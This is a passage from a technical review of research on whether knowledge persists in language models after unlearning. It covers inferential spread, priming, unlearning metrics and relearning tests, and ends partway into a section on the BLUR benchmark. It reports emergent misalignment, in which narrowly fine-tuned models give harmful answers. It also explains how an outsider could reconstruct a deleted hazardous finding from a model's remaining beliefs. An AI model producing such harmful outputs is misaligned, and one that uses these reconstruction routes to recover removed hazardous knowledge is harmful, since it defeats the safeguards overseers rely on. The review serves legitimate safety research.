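- **Coins.** The models saw individual flips and had to infer each coin's bias. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from 80% with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but they differed enough for the researchers to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.
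- **Functions.** The models saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions. They could write definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.
- **Mixture of functions.** The examples came from two functions, with no names to show which was which. The models identified the pair more often than the baseline, but still did poorly.
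- **Parity.** The models learned whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. GPT-3.5 then gave the correct value of each hidden number a probability of 80% on average.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on every task except functions, and it did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. They judged that models of that period were unlikely to infer anything as complicated as a real hazardous fact in this way. They based that judgement on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the difference between the two suggests the ability grows with scale.

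The researchers also placed up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the model did worse on every task. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than by recalling the examples when questioned. If so, deleting the distances from the dataset afterwards would leave "City 50337 is Paris" in the weights, and the laboratory would have no record stating the name because the model had inferred it.

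In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues partly reproduced the city and function tasks on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning with LoRA in every layer failed on both tasks. Using LoRA in only one layer worked well for the function 3x + 2 and to some extent when the hidden city was Tokyo.

LoRA added a vector to the model's internal values in almost the same direction, whatever text the model processed. The researchers also got the same kind of inference by training such a vector directly. They suggest that the model already represents Tokyo, and that training finds a vector that steers the code name towards that representation.

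This might make an inferred fact easy to remove, but someone would first have to find the right vector. The trained vectors bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's internal values for the real name and for the code name. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave quite different vectors. The explanation also depends on the model already knowing the answer under another name. If H were a mechanism that nobody had described before, there might be no representation to steer towards, and it is unclear whether the model could infer H as easily.

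### From a consequence back to its cause

An outsider who notices that a system is unusually confident about A and B may ask it to suggest an explanation. Reasoning this way, from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it, is called abduction. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can do this with facts they learned in training.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then placed sample replies in the conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

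GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin after seeing replies in German. Otherwise, both models struggled to name the chatbot, though they were better at describing its behaviour. GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels than before. One clear success out of three chatbots is weak evidence that an outsider could get a model to name a hidden cause.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had already learned the description of Axolotl picked up this pattern more strongly than one that had not. An earlier fact can therefore change what a model learns from later data. If a laboratory deleted E after the system had trained on other results, the system might have learned something different from those results than a model that never saw E would have.

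### Combining facts that arrive separately

Suppose the system learns E from one new document, and a second establishes that E would imply H. To raise the probability of H in a quick answer, the system has to combine the two without writing anything down. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented characters in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. For example, one fact might be that Russ is married to Hay and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the model is asked where Russ's spouse was born.

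Researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 693 pairs of linked facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that required combining both facts, along with its answer, to teach the models how to connect them. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

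The researchers tried two ways to help Llama connect the facts, but neither worked. A network processes text one layer at a time, so it must identify Hay as Russ's spouse before it can retrieve Hay's birthplace. The researchers therefore forced Llama to store the fact about Russ's spouse in earlier layers than the fact about Hay's birthplace. Separately, they trained it to represent Hay internally while reading the question.

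Immediate answers were correct more often than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and also when the model had learned one of them before the experiment. In the second case, the researchers trained Llama on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, and relied on its earlier training for who created Scala. Llama answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, although it could recall the second fact only about 65% of the time. This fits the Paris result, where the models combined a new fact about a code name with earlier knowledge about French food.

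Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit for facts that a model learns in its original training. Their model recalled 97% of single facts but failed to combine them. Adding text that combined facts about some people helped the model answer new questions about those people, but never about people who had not appeared in any such text.

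Recent models are much better than earlier ones at combining facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered 60% of two-step questions, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and 34% of three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Newly learned facts remain harder to combine. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) used more than 10,000 questions that each required several pieces of information about events in 2024. Fine-tuning on text about those events produced only limited gains.

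A finding therefore seems most likely to spread into quick answers when it connects to established science. If E and the follow-up result F were both new and came from separate documents, the system might not combine them until it reasoned in writing. A report on F that also discussed E would make the connection easier to learn.

### Training on a finding's own implications

Researchers have tried to overcome weak spread by training models on consequences of a new fact that the models wrote out themselves. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 news items, including 15 discoveries in science and history, and wrote five questions about the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

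Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more generally answered well with the news item in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone. The researchers then gave each model the item and had it write paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers to train on. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training on paraphrases helped little, while training on implications or on questions and answers helped considerably. Questions and answers worked best overall, and brought the larger models' maths and coding scores close to those with the item in the prompt.

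Putting the news item before each question and answer in the same training conversation almost wiped out this benefit. Park, Zhang and Tanaka suggest that the model learned very little because the answer is easy to predict when the news is in the context, so training does little to store it in the weights.

A laboratory that searched its files for mentions of E would find memos that state E before discussing its consequences. In these experiments, such memos were the least effective kind of training text. The search would miss notes that assert only the consequences, and the system could learn much more from those.

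In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write implications of a passage that better help a model learn it. Their system, SEAL, asks the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to list several implications of a passage. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list and tests that copy on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. SEAL then trains the model to write more lists like the ones that led to better answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 together.

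| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after learning to write better implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped the model answer questions about it. Since the questions were about the passage, the implications mainly helped the model learn what it reported. Some of them were probably restatements, which the model's lists could include. A laboratory should therefore treat a system's saved implications of E almost as copies of E, even if they never quote it.

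Accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as the model learned new ones, but the researchers did not test whether the information had left the weights. They imagine future models that read academic papers, write large numbers of explanations and implications, and train on them. A scientist AI that worked this way would deliberately spread each finding through its linked beliefs.

### Words that turn up in unrelated answers

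*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) measures how an association learned from a single text spreads to other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. They inserted one text at a time into a model's training, repeating it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. One text describes a fictional connection between hurricanes and joy, and states that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, the model also used "vermilion" to describe the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

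They call this priming. For a keyword $w$ and a set of prompts $c$ on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", the priming score is

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid c)}\right].$$

A score of 10 means that the keyword became ten times as likely on average. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before training. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about one in 1,000, and there was very little priming above that level. This held for three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes.

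Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming by 50% to 95% while the model still learned the text. One adds intermediate steps to the text so that the keyword is less surprising, and the other discards the largest changes to the weights. A laboratory would have to use either method while the system was learning E, when the laboratory might not yet know that E was dangerous.

Slocum and colleagues saw whole facts surface in the same way. They trained a model on false claims that the drug Relyvrio had performed very well in trials for the nerve disease ALS. When asked for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model could bring up Relyvrio as an example. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting every synthetic document with a special tag each reduced these mentions, but the models still brought up their implanted facts somewhat more often than the original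 model did. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the fact, probably because the synthetic documents used words such as "unexpected" far more than ordinary text does.

The researchers also found traces of the implanted fact without asking the models about it. They ran ordinary web text through small Qwen models before and after training on synthetic documents alone, and averaged the difference in internal values. This difference corresponded to words related to the fact. When they added more of it to the trained model's internal values, the model produced text resembling the synthetic documents. Mixing web pages into the training data weakened these traces. Someone with copies of a model from before and after training might therefore learn what the new documents were about without knowing what to ask.

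### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

The broadest changes affect a model's behavior across many subjects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws could make them give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

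*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the broad misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning to a pattern of internal numerical values that exists before fine-tuning. The misalignment rate was normally 27.7%, but it fell to zero when the pattern was blocked throughout training. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Editing the weights after training did not remove the misalignment.

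The size and cause of the effect are less certain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that the change varies across questions and that a model's internal values before training partly predict where it will appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that no one has yet compared the competing explanations on the same test.

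These experiments used many examples of bad behaviour, so they are a poor guide to the effect of one scientific result. But they suggest that a laboratory should check whether learning E changed how the system reasons about a whole field. An outsider who detected such a change would learn little about E itself. In the persona study, four unrelated kinds of training data produced the same internal pattern, so detecting the pattern would not show which kind had caused it.

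### What an outsider could piece together

Suppose E is the result that an obscure catalyst speeds up a dangerous reaction, and H is the mechanism that would explain E. The laboratory deletes the report of E and trains the AI system to stop answering questions about the experiment.

If inferential spread remains, the system may still predict that similar catalysts will work. A chemist could use those predictions to infer H, and might then identify the original catalyst or find a better one. Associative spread might make the system mention the catalyst's name in answers about unrelated chemistry. The name alone would not reveal what the catalyst does, but someone who also knew the mechanism would be close to recovering E. Testing the two kinds of spread separately could therefore make the deletion look safer than it is.

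The teams led by Slocum, Wang and Zweiger trained their models with LoRA, so they could have undone both kinds of spread by discarding the correction. A laboratory could do the same if it had kept E's training run separate, but it would also lose any legitimate results from that run and have to repeat any later training that had built on the corrected model.

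## Deletion experiments: reasoning back to a removed fact

Unless the laboratory kept E's training run separate, it has to remove E from weights that also store everything else the system has learned. Researchers have mostly practised this kind of removal on facts about people and places. Some have also checked whether a fact the model no longer outputs can still be deduced from the facts it retains.

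Suppose a developer trains a model to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the *Harry Potter* books, are brother and sister. The model stops giving that answer, but it still names Arthur Weasley as the father of both, so anyone who asks about their parents can deduce that they are siblings. Researchers call this superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also removes enough supporting facts that the deleted fact no longer follows from what remains.

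### Counting the facts that have to go

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define this with a set of facts, $K$, and a set of rules for combining them, $R$. The deductive closure, $\Omega(K, R)$, contains the facts in $K$ and everything that follows from applying the rules as often as possible. If a method removes the facts in $U$, it has deeply unlearned a target $k$ when

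$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

Deleting a minimal removal set makes the target fact no longer deducible, and putting back any fact in the set makes it deducible again. Like kernel contraction, the deletion has to break every chain of reasoning that leads to the target.

There is often more than one such set. Suppose the model also stores the facts that Molly Weasley is the mother of each child, and under the rules, people who share a parent are siblings. The sibling fact then follows from either the two facts about Arthur or the two about Molly. A minimal removal set contains the sibling fact, one fact about Arthur and one about Molly, so there are four possible sets.

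Recall measures how much of a minimal removal set a method has removed. Since any of the sets would do, the measure uses the one that the method came closest to completing:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Removing only the sibling fact gives a recall of 1/3. Removing it along with both facts about Arthur gives 2/3, because the sibling fact can still be deduced through Molly. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside the chosen set that survive. Here the method needlessly removed one of the two such facts, so accuracy is 1/2.

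Any recall below 1 means the target can still be deduced. The measured recall may be slightly too low, because finding the best-matching minimal set can take impractically long, so the researchers compared each result with only a sample of minimal sets.

They tested this on 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others. They fine-tuned four language models on these facts and tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, using four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent, the simplest, reverses ordinary training to make the target less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the target's probability, but measures the change against the original model to limit how far the new model drifts from it.

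No method reached 0.8 on both measures. Gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 when its recall was at least 0.8. Removing one relationship therefore made the model lose roughly 160 of its 700 facts, and some of the targets could presumably still be deduced. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage. The difficulty came from the supporting facts, because blocking every deduction of one relationship can mean removing more than ten others. Accuracy also fell more on other family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs, which suggests that the damage was mainly to facts resembling the target.

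### When the supporting facts are uncertain

Family rules are strict, whereas E only makes H more likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* comes closer to the laboratory's problem by allowing for partial support and for facts the model only half knows. The researchers took 200 real facts from a public database, choosing ones that each model knew. After trying to remove these facts, they searched each model for each fact's supporting subgraph, the network of remaining facts that connects its subject to its object, here in at most three steps.

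The model answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each candidate fact. The researchers kept a fact if the model chose "yes" and the entropy of its answer, a measure of uncertainty, was no more than 1 bit. An entropy of 0 means complete certainty, and three equally likely answers would give about 1.58. A stronger language model then acted as a judge. It saw only the supporting subgraph and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently someone could infer the target from it. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating:

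$$\frac{\text{rating before} - \text{rating after}}{\text{rating before}}.$$

In one case, the fact to be removed was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the entropy of the model's answer rose from 0.25 to 1.13, so the fact seemed to be gone when tested directly. But the model still had fairly high confidence that B+H was known for a company called Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Together, these two facts make B+H a good guess for who designed the building, though neither proves it.

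Across 40 combinations of model, unlearning method and training format, the score was usually at least 20% lower when the judge saw the supporting facts than when it saw only the target, and in more than half of them it was over 30% lower. Some of these percentages are large only because the method had removed almost nothing, as in one case where the score fell from 0.027 to 0.007. But the gap also appeared where unlearning had seemed to work. One method's score on Llama 3 fell from 0.959 to 0.658 when the judge considered the supporting facts.

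Weakly held facts also helped the judge infer the removed fact. When the researchers counted only facts the model was very sure of, unlearning looked more effective because the stricter test excluded those clues. A laboratory that checked only its system's confident beliefs would likewise overestimate how well unlearning had worked.

The scores depend on the judge, so the researchers compared its ratings on 50 targets with those of three PhD students. The two sets correlated strongly. Some of the largest disagreements involved networks of 50 to 100 facts, in which the students missed routes that the judge found. A laboratory relying on staff to read through a system's beliefs would probably miss some routes too.

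### Cutting every route at the least cost

Deleting the whole supporting subgraph would block these inferences, but it would also remove a lot of useful knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, DUMIC, for finding the facts to delete that would block every route back to the removed fact with the least loss of useful knowledge. DUMIC has three stages.

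The first is a search that starts from the target's subject, Ron. It asks the model for facts about Ron, collects the people and things in the answers, and asks how each is related to him. It repeats this from each new name until a route reaches Ginny or becomes too long. A model may encode a connection that its answers leave out, so the search also uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate the values in the model's intermediate layers into words, which supply extra names to try.

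In the next stage, a language model checks whether the facts on each route would together support the target. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny both attended Hogwarts does not show that they are siblings. The method then tests the original model on each remaining fact, using a multiple-choice question with an "unknown" option. Before this test, it adjusts the probabilities the model gives for its answers so that they better match how often those answers are right.

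The last stage chooses which facts to remove. Each fact costs as much as the model's confidence in it, so the method prefers to sacrifice facts the model is less sure of. If $c(t)$ is the cost of fact $t$, the method finds the cut $C$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t \in C} c(t),$$

where a cut must contain at least one fact from every route. Suppose the search has found the following six facts, with made-up confidences:

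| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.6 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.7 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.8 |
| Fred is Ron's brother | 0.9 |
| Molly is Fred's mother | 0.5 |

Three routes lead from Ron to Ginny: through Arthur, through Molly, and through Fred and then Molly. The last two both use the fact that Molly is Ginny's mother (strength 0.8), so removing that fact and "Arthur is Ginny's father" (0.6) breaks all three routes. The strengths of the removed facts add up to 1.4, and no other cut has a lower total. Removing the weakest fact on each route would give a total of 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.8, and removing all six facts would give 4.4.

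After this cut, the model still contains the facts about Ron's parents and his brother, but no longer contains those about either of Ginny's parents. The result also depends on what the search finds. If the model contained the fact that Fred is Ginny's brother and the search had missed it, the connection between Ron and Ginny could still be deduced through Fred.

The searches missed some routes. On Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens raised the number of accepted routes for 100 targets from 2,218 to 2,618. The researchers had separately built a reference network of 4,122 facts from the seven *Harry Potter* books. A search of that network found 3,197 routes that the model knew. They used those routes to score the results, so a route that DUMIC overlooked could still count against it.

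The next table shows the results on Qwen3.5-27B for NPO with a retain term, which adds ordinary training on facts the model should keep. "Nearby facts kept" is the share of answers that stayed the same on other facts within three steps of the target's subject or object (for example, Ron or Ginny).

| What the method removed | Facts used as targets for removal | Effectiveness | Nearby facts kept |
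|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and whole supporting subgraphs | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cuts | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

The cut was slightly less effective than removing the whole subgraph but preserved far more of the nearby knowledge. However, the last column excludes the supporting facts, so forgetting who Ginny's parents are does not count as damage.

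Some of the improvement over target-only removal came from more training. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only training set to 236 examples, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716. That accounts for about half of the gap between the first and last rows, and the choice of supporting facts accounts for the rest.

On Qwen, the cut also worked best with this method. With four other methods, target-only removal already scored about 0.8, and the cut raised the score to between 0.905 and 0.936. But the share of nearby facts the model kept fell from between 0.85 and 0.89 to between 0.74 and 0.79. When the researchers used LoRA with NPO and the retain term, both scores were negative (−0.377 for target-only removal and −0.051 for the cut) because the model had become more confident about many of the remaining routes.

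Average effectiveness across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search covered the additional targets less thoroughly. Removing one finding would be easier in this respect, unless a laboratory also had to treat every belief derived from it as a separate target.

### A broken route and a failed reconstruction

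The effectiveness score in these minimum-cut experiments does not record whether anyone could still reconstruct the sibling fact. It measures the model's confidence in the supporting facts. A route is only as strong as its weakest fact, so if $C(P)$ is the lowest confidence on route $P$, the route's score is

$$s(P) = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{after}}(P)}{C_{\text{before}}(P)}.$$

If the weakest fact on a route falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the route scores 0.5. If the model gets any fact on the route wrong or answers "unknown", the route scores 1. The researchers average over the routes to each target, then over the targets.

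A target with ten routes therefore scores 0.9 when nine are broken, although the remaining route is enough to deduce the fact. A model that can no longer answer anything scores 1. This seems to have happened with Gemma 4, where removing whole subgraphs by gradient ascent gave a perfect effectiveness score but reduced both nearby knowledge and performance on a reasoning test to zero.

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) trained models to forget facts using only direct questions. They then tested the models' answers to reverse questions and to multi-step questions, which reach the same fact through one or two others. If the fact were the capital of a country, the reverse question would ask which country the city is the capital of. A score of 1 means the model's answers no longer overlap with the correct ones. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions,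 0.406 on multi-step questions and 0.209 on reverse questions.

The researchers' own method, which also trains the model to preserve neighbouring facts, scored 1.000 on direct and multi-step questions and 0.725 on reverse ones. Multi-step questions are therefore not always the hardest to block. But a model that fails a multi-step question can still be able to state each supporting fact, so an outsider could ask for those facts one at a time and make the deduction.

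A removed fact can also remain in a model through its consequences. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. This resembles a system that has lost E but still predicts A. The researchers built questions with six logical forms and measured the drop in accuracy on each form as a percentage of the original accuracy.

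The task vectors method trains a copy of the model to memorise the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. On Llama 3.1, it reduced accuracy by 63.5% on ordinary chains of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning from a false consequence back to a false premise. Other methods had different weak points, and one left the model more accurate on those backward questions than it was before deletion. Testing one kind of indirect question would therefore reveal little about the others.

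### Facts with many connections

The number of connections a fact has might also affect how easily a method can remove it. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with questions about *Harry Potter* and about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They built a network linking people, places and things that appeared together in the source texts, then scored each question's "entanglement" by how central the names in it were to the network.

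Before unlearning, the four models tested recalled the answers to more entangled questions better, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The researchers then removed each whole subject in two ways. The first method retrained the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text, which weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing unrelated answers, and it reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25 in all eight combinations of subject and model. After the second method, the models were slightly less likely to recall well-connected facts than less connected ones.

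Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many others in the set, and that gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly. This would fit the earlier evidence that editing one fact disturbs others the model represents similarly. But a correlation of −0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation in recall, and the score is based on the names in the question rather than the connections inside the model. A question that names more people may simply give the model more clues.

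The reversal also came from removing a whole subject at once, which changed each shared parameter many times. Removing E alone would change them far fewer times. If the laboratory removed E together with H, A, B and the saved explanations that connect them, the conditions would be closer to those that produced the reversal, and the method might do more damage to the established chemistry around them.

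### Beliefs that came after the finding

Most of the supporting facts in these experiments do not depend on the target. Arthur is Ron's father whether or not anyone has said that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so blocking the deduction means removing legitimate knowledge. The beliefs derived from E are different, because the system raised its probabilities for H, A and B as a result of the experiment. In principle, the laboratory can find these beliefs by date or provenance (a record of what each belief came from) and withdraw them without giving up older science.

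A minimum cut weighted by confidence would not account for this difference. Suppose the system gives H a probability of 0.8 after both E and the follow-up experiment, and can infer E by combining H with an older fact that it holds at 0.6. The minimum cut removes the older fact, which has the lower weight, and keeps H. The laboratory could change this by basing the weights on provenance, with low weights for derived beliefs and high weights for independently supported ones.

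It would also need a different goal for each belief. The unlearning methods in these experiments are designed to stop the model from giving an answer, and the effectiveness score rises as confidence falls. But the laboratory wants to return A to its original 0.17, as in variational unlearning. Pushing A down to 0 would score well, but might suggest to an outsider that somebody had tampered with the answer.

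Using recorded sources to trace what was derived from a deleted fact has worked when the derived material is text in an external memory. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a private code, copied its memory into a summary, and then deleted the original message. A single question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, but never from an otherwise identical system that had not received it. When memory held only the separate parts of the code and the rule for joining them was public, three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Removing or rebuilding every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message reduced recovery to zero. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) also reports that deleting only the raw record left the copy in the summary as recoverable as if nothing had been deleted,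 while treating every derived copy reduced recovery to zero.

These summaries repeated the secret, so they were closer to copies of the record than to new conclusions such as H. The benchmark designed by Saleh and colleagues also records every source, which a working laboratory may not manage to do. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes keeping such records for conversations, by tracking which earlier messages each new one depends on, so that deleting a message also deletes those that depend on it. Database researchers have studied the opposite problem, which *MemShift* (2026) describes as choosing which source entries to delete so that a derived entry disappears. The laboratory might need both methods, since it would follow E forward to H and then look for other entries that still imply H.

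Records of this kind are easy to lose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent memory, points out that summarising material without its detail also destroys the records needed to trace what to delete. Training has much the same effect, because beliefs are stored in the weights without a date or source. The laboratory could still compare copies of the model from before and after E and list the beliefs that changed. This would narrow the search, but unrelated data from the same period would have changed some of those beliefs, so the laboratory would have to check them against its records of what the system trained on.

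A finding learned late in training may also respond differently to unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared six copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each given the same kinds of training in a different order. The researchers then trained each copy not to give one unsafe response. In two copies, a paraphrase of that response also became much less likely, but in the other four only the exact wording did. A method that removes a fact from a model's original training might therefore fail on a result the system learned recently. Before relying on such a method, the laboratory could test it on a harmless finding added at the same stage of training.

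## Relearning experiments: how quickly removed knowledge returns

Relearning tests check whether a removed finding is still in a model's weights by training the model a little more. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an earlier result on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The original model scored 64.4%. After unlearning, the score fell to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After the unlearned model was trained on five examples, none from the material it was meant to forget, it scored 62.4%.

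Five examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived. Other results are harder to interpret because the extra training can itself teach the answers. Feng and colleagues showed this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before the authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had no old knowledge to recover. The questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing anything about the author.

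Tests that only change the prompt can have the same problem. An automatically optimised prompt of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information. Encoding the right answers to 55% of a 1,300-question test with four options per question takes about 1,430 bits, so such a prompt could in principle raise a model's score to 55% by supplying the answers. Feng and colleagues prepared one such prompt using a model that had memorised the test. The prompt raised an ordinary small model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend tests that add as little information as possible.

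### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's test retrains a model on one group of removed facts and then tests it on another group, V. It avoids this problem because knowing some of the facts doesn't help in guessing the others. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain.

They used four sets of facts, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing in each:

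- the years of major events in the 20th century;
- general-knowledge questions from subject categories with little in common;
- questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, after a filter had discarded near-duplicates;
- random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

The researchers tried three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the facts to be removed with ordinary training on other material. RMU disrupts the model's internal values when the model processes the material to be removed. The third method trains the model on random wrong answers. The researchers unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact in every format.

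Their main measure is

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The recovery rate, which is the retrained model's accuracy divided by the original model's, was at least 88% for the three sets of facts from the model's original training. This held for every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, or about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the historical dates even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%.

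The researchers also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was still in a model. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then trained only the second half to stop giving the answers, leaving the first half unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

A low score after retraining is weaker evidence that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others.

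Deeb and Roger define successful removal in a way that also applies to a single finding. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those of a model that had learned the other year. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method,

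$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

A laboratory could use this idea for E, which has no second group of facts to test. It would train one copy of the cleaned system on the real result and another on an equally plausible false one. If the system still holds information about E, it should learn the real result faster, whereas a system that is just quick to learn should learn both at the same speed. The laboratory would have to run the same comparison on a never-saw model, because older science may make the real result easier to learn.

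### When the model learned the fact late

Unlike the other facts, the invented birthdays had a high recovery rate only with RMU. With the other two methods, the rate was below 35%, which may be little better than guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They therefore warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from a model's original training.

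This result comes from a single dataset and is sensitive to small errors in the data. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave a few names two different birthdays, and the test recovered the facts with that version. Correcting the error reversed the conclusion for gradient difference and wrong-answer training.

The warning is partly good news for a laboratory with one late finding, because E may be easier to remove than the 88% figure suggests if the system learned it in a short fine-tuning run. But this may not hold for E, which is supposed to change H, A and B, while nothing else in the model depends on an invented person's birthday. A scientist AI might also have no late stage, because a system built to the 2026 design would learn E along with everything else in its next training run. A laboratory that notices the danger before that run should remove the record then, rather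 than rely on unlearning afterwards.

### What kind of text brings knowledge back

People often fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes after it has unlearned something. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to test whether this can accidentally undo the unlearning. They retrained unlearned models on text at three levels of relevance, none of which contained the answers to the test questions. For a model that had unlearned *Harry Potter*, the most relevant text described the main character, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text.

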